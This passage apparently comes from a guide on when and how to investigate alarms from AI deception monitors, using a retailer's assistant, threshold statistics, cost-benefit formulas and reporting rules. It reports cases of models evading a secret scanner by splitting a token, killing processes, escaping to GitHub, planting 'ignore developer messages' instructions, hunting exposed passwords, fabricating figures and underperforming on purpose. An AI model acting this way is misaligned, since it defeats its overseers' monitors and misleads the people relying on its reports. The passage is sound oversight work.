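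The investigation should go ahead even if the action failed. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI looks into any failure of a safeguard, whether or not harm followed. In a case from the company's July account of its long-running model, staff added new monitoring and then replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. One of the actions the monitor missed was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its workspace, which timed out. OpenAI classed this as low severity, perhaps fairly, since the damage would have stayed within one workspace. But the timeout was luck, and it doesn't make another attempt less likely.

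### More alarms than chance would produce

For less serious failures, the operator can wait for a cluster of flags before investigating. If the retailer's assistant writes 10,000 replies a day, the alarm flags about 142 of them. If the flags are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 12, the square root of 142.

A rule that starts an investigation at 166 flags, two standard deviations above the average, would do so by chance about eight times a year. At 178 flags, or three standard deviations, it would do so about once every two years. Thresholds for rare alarms are much lower. An alarm that usually fires twice a week should fire six times in one week by chance slightly less than once a year.

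Real flags aren't independent. A single marketing email can lead 200 customers to ask the same question, and a soothing answer to it may set off the alarm every time. The retailer should estimate the normal spread from past daily counts, which will probably give a figure wider than 12, and check what the extra flags have in common. Forty extra flags on different topics may just mean a busy day, but if all forty follow the same failed tool call, that failure is a possible cause to investigate.

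### Monitors that disagree

Disagreement between two monitors is normal. An accurate reviewer would clear 99 of the retailer's 142 flagged replies, so the probe and the reviewer would disagree on 70% of them even if both worked as expected. Investigating every disagreement would waste a lot of time.

A change in the share of flags the reviewer clears is more informative. If the reviewer starts clearing 90% of flags, the probe may be raising more false alarms or the reviewer may have stopped opening the ledger. Checking 20 of the cleared replies against the ledger should show which. If several are false, the reviewer is clearing lies, and those lies are already reaching customers.

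Disagreement also deserves attention when the monitors cover different amounts of the same session. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked the long-running model because its command contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the program ran, so the whole token never appeared in one place. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checks the whole session could catch this plan even if one that checks single actions passes every step. When only the whole-session monitor fires, the operator should assume that the single-action monitor has missed something until someone shows otherwise.

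### An alarm that goes quiet

Fewer flags can be a reason to investigate. In the earlier case, the retailer retrains its assistant and the number of flags falls from 142 to 40. Even a perfectly honest assistant should set off the alarm about 100 times in 10,000 replies, because the false positive rate is 1%, so greater honesty can't explain a count of 40. The alarm may be responding differently to honest replies, perhaps because of representation drift or a new writing style, or some replies may not be reaching it. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that before August 2026 its monitoring left out some training and other runs in which models used tools.

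A fall to 110 flags is harder to interpret. If the alarm's error rates haven't changed, the number of flags is

100 + 0.42 × (number of deceptive replies)

and 110 flags would mean that deception had dropped from 100 replies in 10,000 to about 24. The retailer can check this by comparing a random sample of replies with the ledger. In a sample of 3,000, it should find about 7 false replies if deception has really fallen that far, and about 30 if nothing has changed. A sample of 500 would be too small, since it should contain about one false reply in the first case and five in the second, and chance could easily hide the difference.

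If the flags have fallen but the ledger count hasn't, the retailer should stop relying on the alarm as a measure of honesty and find out what changed.

### A new model, new data or a plan to retrain

When the model is updated, the alarm should be retested automatically, and a full investigation should follow only if the retest goes badly. Judging by Duan's tests, the retest will often go badly, even after routine fine-tuning. The same rule should apply when the traffic changes, for example when the retailer opens in another country or gives the assistant a new tool.

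A more capable model can also make an old alarm inadequate, even if the alarm's scoring stays the same. Earlier OpenAI models had given up at the barrier that the long-running model got past to reach GitHub. A threshold that developers chose based on those earlier models may be far too lax for one that keeps trying for an hour. On August 7, when OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring from training runs and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools.

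A developer should always start a causal investigation before changing a model's weights based on an alarm, even if nothing else looks wrong. This includes using the alarm's scores to choose training examples. Such a change is lasting and can weaken the alarm, so the developer should first have a held-out measure ready and know whether the flagged signal helps cause the failure. If the investigation can't determine whether it does, the developer can still block and review.

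### What is an investigation worth?

When none of these triggers clearly applies, the operator can weigh the resources an investigation would take against its likely benefit. Decision analysts call that benefit the value of information. It is zero if the operator would do the same thing whatever the investigation found.

Let q be the chance that the alarms come from a lasting fault, and d the chance that the investigation finds the cause. Finding a fault avoids harm worth H. If there is no fault, finding out why the alarm fires saves S on future false alarms. The investigation costs K. It is worthwhile when

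d × [q·H + (1 − q)·S] > K

Suppose the retailer estimates a 5% chance of a lasting fault and a 60% chance of finding the cause. A fault would do $2 million of avoidable harm, fixing a faulty alarm would save $100,000, and the investigation would cost $40,000.

- if there is a fault: 0.60 × 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $60,000
- if there is none: 0.60 × 0.95 × $100,000 = $57,000

The expected gain is $117,000, or $77,000 after costs, so the retailer should investigate. Nearly half of the gain comes from the case in which nothing is wrong with the assistant.

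The table shows what happens when the retailer changes its estimates and keeps the cost at $40,000.

| Change | Expected gain | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $117,000 | Yes |
| Chance of a fault is 1% | $71,400 | Yes |
| No savings on false alarms | $60,000 | Yes |
| No savings, and chance of a fault is 3% | $36,000 | No |
| Chance of finding the cause is 20% | $39,000 | No |
| A block already prevents 80% of the harm, and savings are only $20,000 | $23,400 | No |

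Investigating is no longer worthwhile if the chance of finding the cause drops below about 21%, or if the cost rises above $117,000. A lower chance of a fault can't change the answer by itself, because fixing the alarm is worth the money even if there is certainly no fault. Operators probably know least about their chance of finding the cause, and their own record may be the best guide. A company that has found the cause in four of its last ten investigations would use about 40%.

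The rule also assumes that a failed investigation wastes only time and money, but such an investigation may leave investigators confident in the wrong cause. If acting on that cause would lose the retailer $500,000, a 15% chance of doing so is an expected loss of $75,000, which would cancel nearly all of the $77,000.

The estimates matter less when the possible harm is very large. If $2 billion is at stake and the chance of a fault is one in 10,000, an investigation with a 60% chance of success is already worth $120,000. A single alarm on a severe action therefore doesn't have to wait for this calculation.

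### Lessons from factory alarms

Oil refineries and chemical plants have long had too many alarms, and their engineers have written standards for managing them. ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that needs a timely response from an operator. Engineers following it document each alarm's purpose, its likely consequences and the response it calls for, and they review alarms when the plant changes. If nobody can say how the retailer should respond to a flag, it belongs in a log to be counted later rather than sent to a reviewer.

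According to EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, one operator can very likely manage a long-run average of up to about one alarm every ten minutes. A reviewer who handled all 142 of the retailer's daily flags in an eight-hour shift would get one every 3.4 minutes. The comparison is rough, because control-room staff also have a plant to run, while a reviewer may have no other duties.

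ISA-18.2 also allows operators to "shelve" a nuisance alarm, which means silencing it temporarily under set controls. AI operators could do the same when, for example, a probe floods the queue with alarms during a sale. Someone could silence the probe for a day and log their name and a written reason. The silencing would end automatically, since a temporary fix may otherwise become permanent unnoticed.

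A plant alarm usually monitors a quantity that engineers understand, such as pressure in a tank, and they know which physical limit it protects. Engineers don't have that knowledge for a deception probe, so the retailer can't learn what its alarm means by borrowing the paperwork.

### Running the case

The investigator first needs to save the exact tokens (including hidden instructions and tool results), the sampling settings, the scores from every monitor, and the versions of the model and the probe. A random sample of unflagged replies from the same period is just as necessary, because the investigator can't tell what sets the flagged replies apart without comparing them with unflagged ones.

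Saving the residual stream at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B takes about 1.3 megabytes per token (8,192 numbers per layer, at two bytes each), so a 19,000-token agent session would fill about 25 gigabytes. Saving only the layer that the probe reads would take about 0.3 gigabytes. If the operator keeps the old weights, it can save just the text and recompute nearly the same activations later. Transcripts contain customers' data, so the retailer should limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

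While the case is open, the interim limit should cover the suspected failure and as little else as possible. The retailer might stop the assistant from giving refund dates unless the ledger lookup has succeeded, and leave its other answers alone. Similarly, but on a larger scale, OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model, built new tests from the incidents, improved the training and monitoring, and restored limited access. The new monitor can pause a session, and the user can resume it if the alarm was false.

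One named person should own the case and have the authority to keep the limit in place even if a sales manager asks to lift it. That person needs deadlines, such as one day to rerun the flagged cases and two weeks to give a full answer. The final deadline should force a decision even if nobody has found the cause. Otherwise an inconvenient investigation can stay open for months while the failures continue.

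The owner can close the case as solved once a measure other than the alarm shows that the repair works on new conversations. As a rough guide, 3,000 conversations in a row without a false refund date would suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true rate of false dates is below 0.1%. OpenAI used a looser standard before restoring access. Staff replayed a small set of past cases, in which the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the misses to be minor. It reports no serious circumvention over the next several weeks, which is encouraging, but this evidence comes from limited use inside one company.

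Before closing a case as a false alarm, the owner needs evidence that the alarm was false. The investigator should identify what the probe responded to, add harmless examples of it to the probe's training data, and confirm that the retrained probe still catches known failures. If the cause remains unknown, the owner can close the case only by accepting the risk in writing, keeping any limits the risk still requires, and stating what would reopen the case, such as ten more flags of the same kind in a week.

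### When does an alarm become a reportable incident?

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident the statute recognises require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm.

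The fourth kind of incident is closer to what internal alarms are meant to detect. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A deception alarm could be the first sign of such an incident, but the developer would still have to establish that the deception happened and that it demonstrated the higher risk.

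| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, highest-priority alert | The system pages the teams | 30 minutes to show the flag is false, or pause |
| OpenAI, voluntary disclosure | A case is ready to disclose | 6 business days |
| OpenAI, voluntary disclosure | A case needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
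| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A large developer learns of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |

California's reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never investigates its alarms may never discover anything it has to report. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, reduced this risk by also starting the deadline when a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

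OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out a voluntary scheme that covers much less severe events. In one of the first six reports, an unreleased model had put instructions to ignore developer messages in 27 summaries of its own context. In another, a model searched GitHub for exposed passwords to data services, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. As Fried and Sabin describe them, neither case involved injury. Employees can flag a suspected case and appeal to senior leadership if others decide against disclosure. Cases that involve third parties or need a larger investigation can take longer than 12 business days.

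The retailer isn't a frontier developer, so neither state's law would apply to its refund alarm. It may have duties to its customers under other laws, and it can set its own disclosure deadline.

### Slow investigations and missing answers

Investigations can take weeks and still end without an answer. OpenAI kept its most capable models idle for 11 days while it searched for the cause of one network escape and made repairs, even though that case left a clear technical trail. A model's motives are harder to establish. In comments on Aditya and Gerson's work, a researcher who had studied deliberate underperformance by OpenAI's o3 described running many variations of the test, largely because people often objected that the model was just confused. Another innocent explanation can remain possible after each new test.

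A low success rate is a reason to investigate in stages. Suppose the retailer splits its $40,000 investigation in two. The first stage is $5,000 of reruns and prompt edits, which find the cause 35% of the time. The second is $35,000 of work on activations and training, which raises the total success rate to 60%. The retailer needs the second stage in only 65% of cases, so the average cost falls to $27,750. If the first stage fails, the second has a 38% chance of success and an expected gain of $75,000, assuming that the failure hasn't changed the other estimates. This is more than the $35,000 cost, so the second stage is still worth doing. If its chance of success were only 10%, the expected gain would be $19,500, and the retailer should stop after the first stage.

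If the retailer stops the investigation, it can keep blocking or reviewing flagged replies, and it has learned that it doesn't understand the signal well enough to train on it.

The objection is sometimes right. If one more line in the prompt might stop the false refund dates, the retailer should try it before paying $40,000 for an explanation. If the false dates disappear, the retailer may never learn exactly why the alarm fired, and for refunds it may not need to. If they continue, the retailer has ruled out one explanation in an afternoon.
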